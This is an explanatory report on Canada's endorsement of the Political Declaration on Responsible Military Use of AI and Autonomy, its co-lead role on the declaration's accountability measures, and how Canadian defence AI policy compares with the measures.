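# Canada and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

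## What did Canada endorse in November 2023?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page statement of how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States drafted it, and Canada was on the first public list of endorsers, on 1 November 2023. The text has ten measures, lettered A to J, followed by six commitments on how endorsing states will advance them. It is a political promise, not a treaty, so endorsing it gave Canada no new legal duties and did not change its existing duties under international law. The declaration covers almost any military use of AI, from payroll software to weapons, and bans none of them.

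### How the list of endorsers grew

The US State Department released a first draft on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Dutch government organised with South Korea as co-host. No other government publicly signed the draft. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as the draft's main failing. Washington had still announced no endorsers by 30 October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published that day under the name of the American Society of International Law.

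Two days later Kamala Harris, then US vice president, announced in London that other governments had joined. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) for her visit names 31 of them, including Canada, for a total of 32 with the United States. The list is current "as of November 1" but doesn't date each country's endorsement, so Canada may have told Washington of its endorsement somewhat earlier.

The declaration's implementation was then launched on 13 November. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a short press statement, lists 45 endorsing states besides the United States. The list again includes Canada, along with 14 new endorsers, among them the Netherlands and South Korea, the two hosts of the February summit.

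Other sources give different totals for the same few weeks. The White House's *ICYMI*, a summary of Harris's speech, gives 30 countries for 1 November instead of 31. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported that 45 countries joined on 13 November, but that total includes governments, Canada's among them, that were already on the earlier list. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, put the total at 47 by 22 November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the final version of the text to 9 November, which is puzzling because the White House had named Canada as an endorser eight days earlier.

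### The other document from The Hague

The February summit produced a separate text, the REAIM Call to Action, which some accounts confuse with the declaration. Government representatives agreed on the Call at a two-day meeting of some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Fifty-seven governments backed it, including China, which is not on the declaration's 2023 lists of endorsing states. Canada supports both texts, and Global Affairs Canada, its foreign ministry, names them separately in a later statement.

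The Call, which REAIM (2023) set out in 25 numbered paragraphs, is open to companies, universities and civil society as well as governments, while the declaration is open only to states. Much of the Call consists of acknowledgements and invitations. For example, its supporters recognise that a military that adopts AI too late may fall behind while one that adopts it too early may cause inadvertent harm, and they invite states to write national strategies. They also pledge to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. Each of the declaration's measures describes something a state should do about its own military AI.

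West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, mistakenly dates the declaration's 32 endorsements to the February summit. The declaration had 32 endorsements on 1 November, while the 57 endorsements in February were for the Call to Action. The error matters slightly more than usual because West, a Canadian law professor, wrote the paper to support Canada's later work as co-lead of the declaration's accountability group.

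### What the ten measures cover

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, whose full final text is available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines its two main terms loosely. Artificial intelligence is a machine's ability to do tasks that would normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making recommendations. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it.

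The declaration covers "military AI capabilities". In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that this term includes more than autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action after activation. It also includes decision support systems, which give a person information or options for a decision, and software for payroll, recruitment, promotion and sorting intelligence data. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a law professor and army legal adviser, did not. Their commentary is a good guide to what the American drafters intended, though Canada endorsed the declaration and not the commentary.

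**Law and oversight (A, B, C).** States should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles. They should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI consistent with international law, particularly international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules include distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain) and precaution. States should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians, which Steene and Jenks read as an invitation to do more than the law requires.

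Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications. Other measures cover the use of a system in operations. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of this oversight. With some exceptions, the directive requires senior officials to review a system before formal development and again before the military fields it.

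**People (E, G).** Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy or use military AI. Those who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do. The training is meant to help them judge each use in its context and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its error rate warrants. For example, an officer with this bias might approve every target on a screen because the software put it there.

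**Design and testing (D, F, H, I).** States should take steps to minimise unintended bias. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to the state's own relevant defence personnel, who should also be able to audit them. Each capability should have explicit, well-defined uses and be engineered for them. States should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. For systems that keep learning after deployment, states should check, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded.

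**Failure (J).** States should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks give a non-weapon example, the AI-enabled monitoring on a space-launch vehicle that can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

### The qualifiers

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks defend the word in the measures on testing and safeguards, arguing that the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing and the stricter the safeguards should be. A sliding standard of this kind is hard to avoid in a text that covers both payroll and missiles.

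They give practical reasons for the other qualifiers too. Measure E refers to "relevant" personnel because different people build, field and operate a given system, and few do all three. Measure D concerns "unintended" bias because a military may want some bias. It might, for example, want software that screens candidates for promotion to favour air defence officers or people with language skills. The standard is to "minimize" bias because nobody could eliminate it.

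The word "relevant" has a stronger effect in measure F. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the measure does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to understand or audit a system. It gives no right of access to a parliamentary committee, a court or an allied government.

"Appropriate care" is the hardest of these terms to interpret, because the declaration does not define it. West points out that it is not a standard in international humanitarian law or international criminal law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does use the phrase. West offers her own, sensible reading, which is that commanders and operators must make conscious decisions about a system in its particular context, based on how it works, their training on it, what they know of the target and surroundings, and the law. Canada could endorse measure E without settling what its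 forces must do differently, and that question was a large part of what the accountability group later had to work on.

### The six commitments

The measures describe what states "should" do. The commitments change the verb: endorsing states "will" do the following.

- Implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI.
- Make their commitment public and release appropriate information on how they are implementing the measures.
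- Support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful military use of AI.
- Continue discussions with the other endorsing states.
- Promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones that the endorsing states find appropriate.
- Engage the rest of the international community, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

Most of these commitments are hard for an outsider to check. For instance, only people with access to a training course and the targeting tool it covers can judge whether the course gives operators a sufficient understanding of the tool. The second commitment is the exception. Anyone can check whether a government has made its endorsement public, as Canada has, and whether it has published information on implementation. The commitment covers only "appropriate" information, which leaves room for military secrecy, and it sets no deadline or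 format. But a government that released nothing would have difficulty claiming to have kept the promise on implementation.

### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not ban any weapon or use of AI, require a particular level of human control, or set up any means of verification. No body receives reports, inspects systems or decides whether a state has followed the declaration. The introduction calls for military AI to be used "within a responsible human chain of command and control", but a chain of command can be responsible for a weapon without a person approving each attack.

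The February draft was somewhat more demanding. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the draft's twelve practices. Ten of them were revised and became measures A to J. The practice on continued discussions moved into the commitments, and the one on nuclear weapons was dropped.

| Subject | Draft of February 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
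| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care, with no mention of levels of judgment |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own relevant defence personnel |
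| Exports | Discussions should include exports of military AI | Nothing |
| Protection of civilians | Only the general duty to comply with humanitarian law | States should also consider using AI to improve it |
| Automation bias | Nothing | Training should reduce the risk |

The final declaration left out the draft's reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States prefers that term and rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase from the UN talks that governments and campaigners had argued over for a decade. West finds it unsurprising that a text meant to build consensus uses neither term. West still sees the main elements of both ideas in measures E to G, except for where in the process a human must be involved, which is the subject of much of the argument over autonomous weapons.

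### The argument over a non-binding text

Before the declaration, states had spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions require consensus. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, by 2023 a clear majority of states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States opposed one, and the talks had produced only modest results. In July 2023, the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026.

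Campaigners for a treaty saw the American text as a diversion. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had put forward in the UN discussions. A campaign official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Both were criticizing the February draft, but the final version is unlikely to have reassured them, because parts of the draft had been removed by November.

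Supporters answer that states can make progress on a voluntary text while treaty talks are stalled. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, makes this case in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), a reprint of a WIRED article. She thinks the declaration could be a practical path towards binding norms, and criticises the UN process for focusing on a type of weapon that does not exist yet. That criticism is too strong, since the same article describes shipboard defences that already shoot down missiles automatically. Her point about scope is better, because militaries are adopting AI for many tasks, and a malfunction in a system that isn't a weapon could still help to start or widen a conflict. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of those systems.

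The growth in membership is some evidence for the supporters' view. No state other than the United States would publicly sign the draft in February. By mid-November, 45 others had endorsed the declaration, and West counted 54 endorsing states in September 2024. But states join more readily when a text requires little of them, and this one became less demanding on nuclear weapons and human judgment as it gained members. China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the November list.

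The dispute over form reflects a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. If humanitarian law already covers AI, the remaining work is training, testing and legal reviews, and a list of good practices is a reasonable tool. If the law has gaps, good practices cannot fill them. Canada leaned towards the first view in 2024. In *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Government of Canada kept a treaty open as an option but found it unclear what gaps one would fill.

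Three years after the endorsement, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules by 2028, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Around 100 countries had wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, and the agreement left the question open. Voluntary texts have also lost support. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States itself refused to sign the joint declaration at the third REAIM summit in 2026, as did China, Russia and Israel.

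## What did Canada take on as co-lead for accountability?

Canada agreed to lead, with Portugal, the discussions on how states should carry out measures E, F and G of the declaration. These concern the care that people take with military AI, the records of how it is developed and the training of those who use it. The two governments took on the role at the first plenary of endorsing states, held in College Park, Maryland, on 19 and 20 March 2024. Their Accountability Working Group could recommend good practice but could not bind or inspect its members.

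### The plenary and its three groups

The US State Department and the Pentagon organised the meeting at the University of Maryland. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the* (2024), by CISSM, the university research centre that co-hosted the meeting, counts 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, drawing on interviews with US officials, lists 46 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration. By then 54 states had endorsed it, one of them during the meeting, so eight endorsers were absent.

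South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the measures into practice. Much of the agenda drew on the Pentagon's methods, including its Responsible AI Toolkit, which gives officials guidance online. The delegates then formed three working groups, whose leads were to gather views from other governments for a second plenary in 2025.

| Working group | Leads | Measures | Subjects |
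|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, unintended bias |

None of them took Measure A, which covers adopting the principles. The United States took the most technical subjects because it had a comparative advantage there, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense.

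Several sources besides the US officials' account document Canada's role. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists Canada among the five chairing states, and West describes Canada and Portugal as the group's leaders. Canada itself told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 25 October 2024 that it was co-chairing the group with Portugal, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's statement to the First Committee of the 79th session* (2024).

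The role was more prominent than Canada's part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, by one Canadian specialist's account. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, told the House of Commons defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of those talks (testimony on openparliament.ca). She attributed this partly to a lack of resources at the foreign and defence ministries. Canada has still put its name to some proposals there. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) cites draft articles from 2023 and a March 2024 paper on bias in autonomous weapons, each of which Canada submitted with five other states.

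### What the group had to work out

Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' methods as technical exchanges, sharing best practices, and developing technical standards. The three accountability measures required rather different kinds of work.

**Appropriate care (E).** The group had to work out what this undefined standard requires at each stage, from development to use. Steene and Jenks cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy under which care in development means considering risks from the start of a project and trying to reduce them. They write that for people who use the finished system in a war, care includes following humanitarian law. A software engineer would therefore need different guidance under this measure than a platoon commander would.

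**Auditable documentation (F).** Suppose a target-recognition system mistakes a farm lorry for a military truck. Defence staff investigating the error would need to know which images the developers trained the system on, how it performed in tests and which version was running that day. A contractor may hold most of this information, in which case the ministry has to secure access to it when buying the system. Practical guidance would have to specify which records to keep and for how long, because the declaration doesn't.

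**Training against automation bias (G).** Speakers at a Toronto panel in May 2026, including an adviser from the Canadian military's AI centre, warned of "rubber stamping", where an operator keeps formal authority but no longer properly reviews the AI's recommendations. The NATO Association of Canada's report on the event, *AI and Warfare* (2026), links the problem to speed, since the time available for a decision can shrink from minutes to seconds. Teaching operators how the software works won't help much if they have no time to question its recommendations.

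### Care, control and judgment

West's September 2024 paper addresses these questions. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it, and Canada's Department of National Defence (DND) partly funded it through a research programme. The opinions are West's own. She served in the Canadian Armed Forces for ten years before becoming a lawyer.

West interprets "appropriate care" as a conscious decision suited to the context, a reading she reaches by comparing the term with two older phrases. Accounts of "meaningful human control" differ, but West finds that they usually require a well-trained person who decides knowingly, with enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and a system that behaves predictably. Many humanitarian organisations also want a human operator to take a positive step to authorise direct attacks. West cites Human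 Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, as examples.

The United States instead favors "appropriate human judgment" because control does not guarantee good decisions. An operator can have complete control of a weapon and still fire it at the wrong target. In the US view, judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch and then let the weapon select its targets.

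The difference is easiest to see with a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks one without further human approval. If the commander had studied the area, understood the drone and limited its mission accordingly, the launch could satisfy West's reading of appropriate care. The attack would still fail a test that requires human authorisation of the attack itself, because nobody approved the strike on that particular radar. West leaves aside whether such authorisation is required, which makes her reading easier for a large group of states to accept but does not resolve the main disagreement.

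Her definition also has a narrower gap, in that it describes what commanders and operators should do but leaves out developers, to whom measure E also applies. The Pentagon's advice to consider risks from the start of a project would be a sensible addition.

States have since come closer to agreeing on the wording. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that most states in the UN talks in Geneva in 2025 supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implies both control and judgment, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance on how to comply with that law.

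### The same decision at sea and in a town

West argues that nothing about AI makes it inherently incompatible with humanitarian law. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on the system and the place, and she lists five things a commander must know before relying on AI for targeting:

1. How far does the battlefield contain people or objects whose status as lawful targets is in doubt?
2. How well can the system tell combatants from non-combatants, and military objects from civilian ones?
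3. How often does the system receive new data, and how does it weigh new information against old?
4. How strongly does it lean towards not engaging ambiguous targets?
5. Can it be set to leave alone lawful targets that the commander's rules of engagement put off limits?

The last two go beyond what the rule of distinction strictly requires, but West includes them because a commander needs to know how the system will behave.

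A naval commander might have software that identifies enemy vessels and recommends attacks. If the ship is in open sea and reliable intelligence shows only enemy warships in the area, the decision is fairly easy. West argues that even a maritime drone unable to tell a warship from a civilian vessel could operate lawfully if no civilian vessels were there. The age of the data still matters, because a freighter can travel 20 nautical miles in an hour and enter an area that was empty at the last update. The commander can set the software to leave unclear contacts alone with little military disadvantage. The rules of engagement may also exclude some lawful targets, such as warships outside a permitted zone.

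A commander might also use similar software in a town where the enemy's fighters wear no uniforms. Suppose 1,000 adults are present, 20 of them fighters, and the software correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It would flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so about seven in ten of the people flagged would be civilians. With the same error rates in a sea that contained only enemy warships, every flag would be correct. The figures are invented, but they show why a commander can't answer the second question with an accuracy rate alone.

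The objections have most force in the town. West reports Human Rights Watch's 2012 argument that machines lack the human qualities needed to assess intentions, which can determine whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. She also reports the ICRC's argument that people surrender or react to wounds in too many ways for programmers to standardise. A person's status can also change between the launch of an attack and the strike.

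West responds to each point. The law already presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt, so developers could weight a system heavily towards that finding. They could also restrict it to targeting people who are doing something obviously hostile, like planting a bomb. She accepts that the research she cites suggests systems can't yet reliably recognise surrender on a changing battlefield. On changes of status, she replies that the law judges an attack by what the commander or operator knew when launching it.

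Her point about doubt is good, though a more cautious system will also miss more fighters. The reply on timing works well for a bullet, which arrives almost at once, but is less convincing for a weapon that searches for an hour. That gives people much more time to surrender or leave, and the commander knows this at launch. West does recommend limits on how long and over what area such weapons operate, which would reduce the problem.

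She also argues that a commander may not rely on the system unless it can distinguish lawful targets, and weigh military advantage against civilian harm, at least as well as the commander's own people could in that situation. In her view, deploying a system that fails this test is a violation even if no civilian is hurt. The duty of precaution can also require a commander to use software that does the job better than people, where that is feasible. In the town, the commander could perhaps use the flags as leads, provided analysts really checked them.

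Some states would rather decide the town case in advance. Palayer and Bruun report that in the 2024 UN talks, the ICRC and a large group of states, including New Zealand and Pakistan, wanted to allow autonomous weapons only in areas without civilians and only against objects, not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed such categorical limits because compliance depends on context. A ban like this would keep autonomous weapons out of the town, but it would not cover software that only makes recommendations, for which West's questions would still be needed.

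### Is there an accountability gap?

Critics of autonomous weapons also worry that so many people are involved in building, programming and deploying a system that investigators might be unable to establish who was responsible for an unlawful attack. West attributes this argument to Human Rights Watch, among others. Even if investigators identified the right person, prosecutors might be unable to prove that he or she intended the crime, knew of it or should have known of it.

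West replies that these problems exist with any complex weapon. Many civilian deaths in war are not crimes today, so she reasonably asks whether AI makes it any harder to hold people to account. She relies on command responsibility, under which commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

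For an autonomous weapon, the inquiry starts with whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon and authorised a use consistent with its purpose and the law. It also covers whether the commander fulfilled their duties if the weapon malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it. In West's account, a commander who fails on any of these points is liable for a resulting war crime. If the fault lies with a manufacturer, tester, programmer or operator, there are ways to hold that person accountable instead.

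West follows the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes in dividing the remaining attacks, those for which no human was at fault, into malfunctions and errors. A malfunction is an unforeseeable hardware failure. West sees no accountability gap here, because any weapon can malfunction and a malfunction without human fault is not a war crime. An error is an unforeseeable software failure, such as when a missile can't adapt to battlefield conditions and hits the wrong target. West accepts that AI increases the risk of errors. No individual is criminally liable for an error, but the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do. It must stop the wrongful conduct, give appropriate guarantees that it won't recur and make full reparations.

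The distinction is hard to apply to real failures. Suppose heat damages a camera, which then sends a distorted image, and the software classifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. The hardware failed first, but better software might have rejected the image. It would be odd for the state's duty to pay to depend on which component an engineer blames, particularly since West holds that the acts of a state's armed forces in a conflict are always attributable to the state.

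The word "unforeseeable" is harder to apply. West writes that the risk of error is inherent in these weapons and that a state accepts it by deploying them. If so, people can foresee that errors will happen, even if they can't predict each one. In the town example, the commander knew the false-alarm rate was 5%, so it would be hard to call an attack on a wrongly flagged civilian an unforeseeable software failure. The inquiry should instead examine the decision to use the system there. Many apparent errors may turn out to result from poor testing or a poor decision to deploy.

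This helps West's case to some extent, because it means people can be held responsible for more incidents. It also depends on good records, since without the documentation that measure F calls for, an investigator may be unable to tell an unforeseeable error from a careless one. States have disagreed about how much of this the law requires. Palayer and Bruun report that the ICRC, Austria and Pakistan, among others, considered weapons incompatible with humanitarian law if nobody can explain their effects and trace them to the people responsible, while the United States disagreed.

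West's conclusion that there is no accountability gap is therefore too strong. She shows that someone, ultimately the state, can be answerable for an unlawful attack. But Human Rights Watch's concern, as she presents it, is largely about individuals, and she concedes that in rare cases no individual will be criminally liable. She gives no evidence of how rare these cases will be, and her own view that AI raises the risk of errors suggests there will be more of them. State responsibility is also an imperfect substitute because, in the process she describes, an injured state invokes it, so victims may depend on a government willing to take up their case.

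### What a commander needs

West thinks the working group should set these debates aside and focus on what would make a responsible commander confident enough to rely on an AI system. She says this confidence comes from predictability, training and discipline, and recommends that Canada adapt its existing military doctrine to provide them.

Predictability comes from testing a system and limiting its use. For systems that keep learning, West draws on law professor Peter Margulies's idea of "dynamic diligence". A unit would monitor the system continuously, adapt it to changing conditions and be able to override it or shut it down at any time. The unit would also keep the data current, test the system regularly and review its performance after operations. Those reviews are useful only if people can understand why the system nominated a target, which is a demanding condition. West does not specify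 how predictable a system must be.

Soldiers need to learn a system first, then use it in small-unit exercises under stress, and finally in large battle simulations, with humanitarian law included at every stage. They also need specific practice in resisting automation bias. Developers must also train the system on data and in conditions like those in the field.

West uses "discipline" to mean that soldiers accept both danger and legal limits. A disciplined soldier would refuse an unlawful order to use an autonomous weapon and would intervene if another member of the unit misused one. Units would need procedures for reporting, investigating and punishing violations, including breaches of their own rules of engagement.

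Most of this is ordinary military practice applied to new equipment. That is probably its main attraction, because a state could start on it without waiting for agreement on a treaty. Much of it also falls within the other two groups' subjects. Testing and shutdown belonged to the assurance group and legal reviews to the oversight group, so Canada and Portugal could not have produced complete guidance for commanders from measures E to G alone.

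### What the group produced

A non-exhaustive search found no paper, meeting record or guidance from the group, and no account by the Portuguese government of its role. The group may well have shared documents only among its members. Breaking Defense reported that US officials valued the process partly because it let governments talk privately. West wrote her paper to support Canada's leadership, not on the group's behalf, so it is not a substitute for the group's own documents.

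There are a few public records of activity. According to CISSM, the leads of all three groups presented plans for the coming year at the March plenary and invited interested endorsing states to take part. A UN side event on the declaration took place on 29 October 2024, four days after Canada mentioned its role to the disarmament committee. The UN Web TV listing for the 72-minute recording refers to expert exchanges, sharing of best practices and capacity-building, but not to any finished product. Palayer and Bruun cite the recording when describing the accountability group's task, so speakers evidently discussed the group.

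Canada said little about the role in other places where it might have come up. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, its defence minister promised that humans would remain at the forefront of significant decisions, with "appropriate accountability mechanisms", according to Department of National Defence's *Minister of National Defence Remarks at the Responsible AI in the Military* (2024). He mentioned neither the declaration nor the working group. The following year, Government of Canada's *Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* urged the UN to pay more attention to automation bias and overreliance on AI, the subject of measure G, but didn't mention the group. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025), a speech on military AI and other subjects to the same UN committee in October 2025, the year the US-led process stopped, didn't mention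 it either.

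## How far does Canadian defence policy match the declaration?

Canada's published defence policy matches most of the declaration's measures in principle and seems stricter than the declaration on lethal force, but it contains much less on procedure. The main document, a 2024 strategy, left the detailed rules to a later ethics framework, which was still awaiting approval when the Department of National Defence (DND) reported on the year to March 2025. The strategy doesn't mention the declaration, so it is weak evidence that the declaration changed Canadian policy.

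### The AI Strategy of March 2024

DND and the Canadian Armed Forces (CAF) announced their first AI strategy on 7 March 2024, in the Department of National Defence's *DM/CDS Message* (2024). This was four months after Canada endorsed the declaration and twelve days before the Maryland plenary. Both organisations aim to be "AI-enabled" by 2030, in work ranging from intelligence and targeting to logistics and administration.

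*When the Teeth Eat the Tail*, a study from before the defence AI strategy, judged Canada's military "badly positioned" for digital transformation even though the country is strong in AI research. In the strategy, the Department of National Defence (2024) largely agreed, reporting that each command was handling AI separately, nobody had a plan to coordinate investment, and staff with AI skills were scarce. Some members of the forces described specialising in AI as "career limiting".

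The strategy has five lines of effort: fielding AI, managing change, ethics and safety, talent and training, and partnerships. Much of it is about speed, and in the foreword the deputy minister and the chief of the defence staff warn that Canada could lose credibility as a fighting force if it can't keep up with its allies.

Most of the material relevant to the declaration is in the ethics chapter, which is also online as the Department of National Defence's *Line of Effort 3*. Staff must justify and document any decision to have AI assist human judgement, and be able to trace and explain the resulting decisions. Everyone who develops, buys or uses a system must understand their role and authority. New AI must comply with the forces' existing rules of engagement and targeting procedures.

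The department also promised to respond to guidance from outside reviewers, including a committee of parliamentarians and the national security review agency. This goes somewhat further than the declaration, because Measure F involves nobody outside the defence establishment, but it is a smaller promise than opening systems to an audit.

The strategy's firmest rule is that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", whereas the declaration requires no particular level of human control. The strategy doesn't define the phrase, but in common usage a human in the loop approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Requiring approval for each attack would rule out the radar-hunting drone. If a commander's decision to launch is enough, the strategy allows the drone and its rule adds little to what the declaration already implies.

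Another weakness is that the strategy describes even the most advanced AI as "narrow", meaning tools for specific tasks, and leaves general AI out of its scope. But it also discusses generative models that write text and code and produce images, which already fit that description poorly in 2024. This matters for measure H, on explicit and well-defined uses, because engineers cannot test a general-purpose model against a single purpose, as they can a tool that predicts engine failures.

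### The AI Centre and the ethics framework

The strategy promised a central hub of expertise like those the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom already had. DND opened its AI Centre in the summer of 2024. According to the department's article *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026), by June 2026 the Centre was offering staff guidance, "responsible AI frameworks" and help with AI literacy. It was also producing playbooks and case studies and keeping an AI Project Inventory, which is meant to reduce duplication and strengthen oversight. The article refers staff to an internal website for these resources.

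The framework has been slower to appear. Under the strategy, the Centre was to write ethics principles, operating practices and a risk framework covering a system's whole life. In September 2024, Bill Blair, then defence minister, told the Seoul summit that Canada "remains committed to developing" a framework for responsible military AI, according to the Department of National Defence transcript. He singled out unintended gender and racial bias as a problem it should address.

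The Department of National Defence's *Departmental Results Report 2024-25* (2025) describes the Defence AI Ethics Framework in its summary as already guiding the development of AI tools, but in its detailed results as "currently pending approval", along with the directive for implementing the strategy. Both could be true if staff were working from a draft. The June 2026 article doesn't name the framework or mention any approval, and a non-exhaustive search found no published version. The framework may be in force internally, but the public record doesn't establish that.

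The implementation directive may matter more than the framework. DND's strategy sets out intentions, and the directive was supposed to turn them into responsibilities and deadlines. Until the directive takes effect, readers know that "we" must document decisions, but not which official is responsible for making sure this happens.

### Where the federal rules stop

Canada has binding rules on automated decisions in government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured review of a system's risks, before putting the system into production. Departments must also publish the results and update the assessment when the system's functions change.

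The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers very little military AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to DND but not to the CAF, which is not a "department" under the Financial Administration Act. The directive covers only administrative decisions, typically about services, benefits or jobs, and excludes research, experiments and national security systems.

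If DND used software to screen applicants for civilian jobs, the directive would require it to assess the software and publish the results. The directive would apparently not apply if the CAF used the same software to screen recruits, though the declaration would cover both uses. The directive does not cover targeting tools run by the CAF. In its strategy, DND acknowledged this kind of gap and told its branches to write guidance together where no policy applies.

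When departments use a national security system for administrative decisions, the guide encourages them to follow every requirement that would not harm national security, even those they are not obliged to follow. They can sometimes publish the impact assessment too, because the Treasury Board designed the form to keep sensitive information out. This weakens the argument that secrecy prevents any useful disclosure about defence software, at least for systems well away from combat.

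Neither of Canada's broader policies appears to fill the gap for combat systems. The defence policy, *Our North, Strong and Free*, came out in April 2024, a month after the AI strategy. DND's short summary of it in the results report covers money and equipment, such as early-warning aircraft and underwater sensors. The summary mentions no rules for military AI, but it may have omitted them for brevity. The national AI strategy, *AI for All*, was published on 4 June 2026. Mines Action Canada, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, found "little mention" in it of defence or weapons. The group welcomed the civilian focus but wanted guardrails, and called for a national law banning autonomous weapon systems.

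### Policy against the measures

The table compares the declaration's measures with Canadian policy. The last column lists what the AI strategy leaves open. Older rules on weapons safety, procurement and training may cover some of these points, since they can apply to equipment whether or not it contains AI.

| Measure | Canadian rule or practice | Left open by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| B: legal review | Treaty duty to review new weapons; all AI must comply with the law | How to review AI that isn't a weapon |
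| C: senior oversight | Governance plan, still in consultation in 2024-25 | Which systems need senior approval |
| D: unintended bias | Analysis of effects on different groups throughout a system's life | Test methods and acceptable results |
| E: appropriate care | Staff must know their role and authority; human in the loop for lethal force | What a person must do to be "in the loop" |
| F: auditability | Documented, traceable and explainable decisions | Which records to keep, and for how long |
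| G: training | Review of training needs; AI literacy work at the AI Centre | How to train operators to resist automation bias |
| H: defined uses | Teams should define the problem before choosing AI | Limits on use once a system is in service |
| I: testing | Testing, validation and certification before use | Standards a system must meet |
| J: safeguards | Risk assessment; communication with other states about accidents | Any requirement to be able to switch a system off |

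Legal review has the firmest basis, which is independent of the declaration. Canada ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1990, and Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Payroll software clearly isn't any of these, but it is harder to decide whether software that recommends targets is. The declaration's Measure B is broader than Article 36 because it covers any military use of AI.

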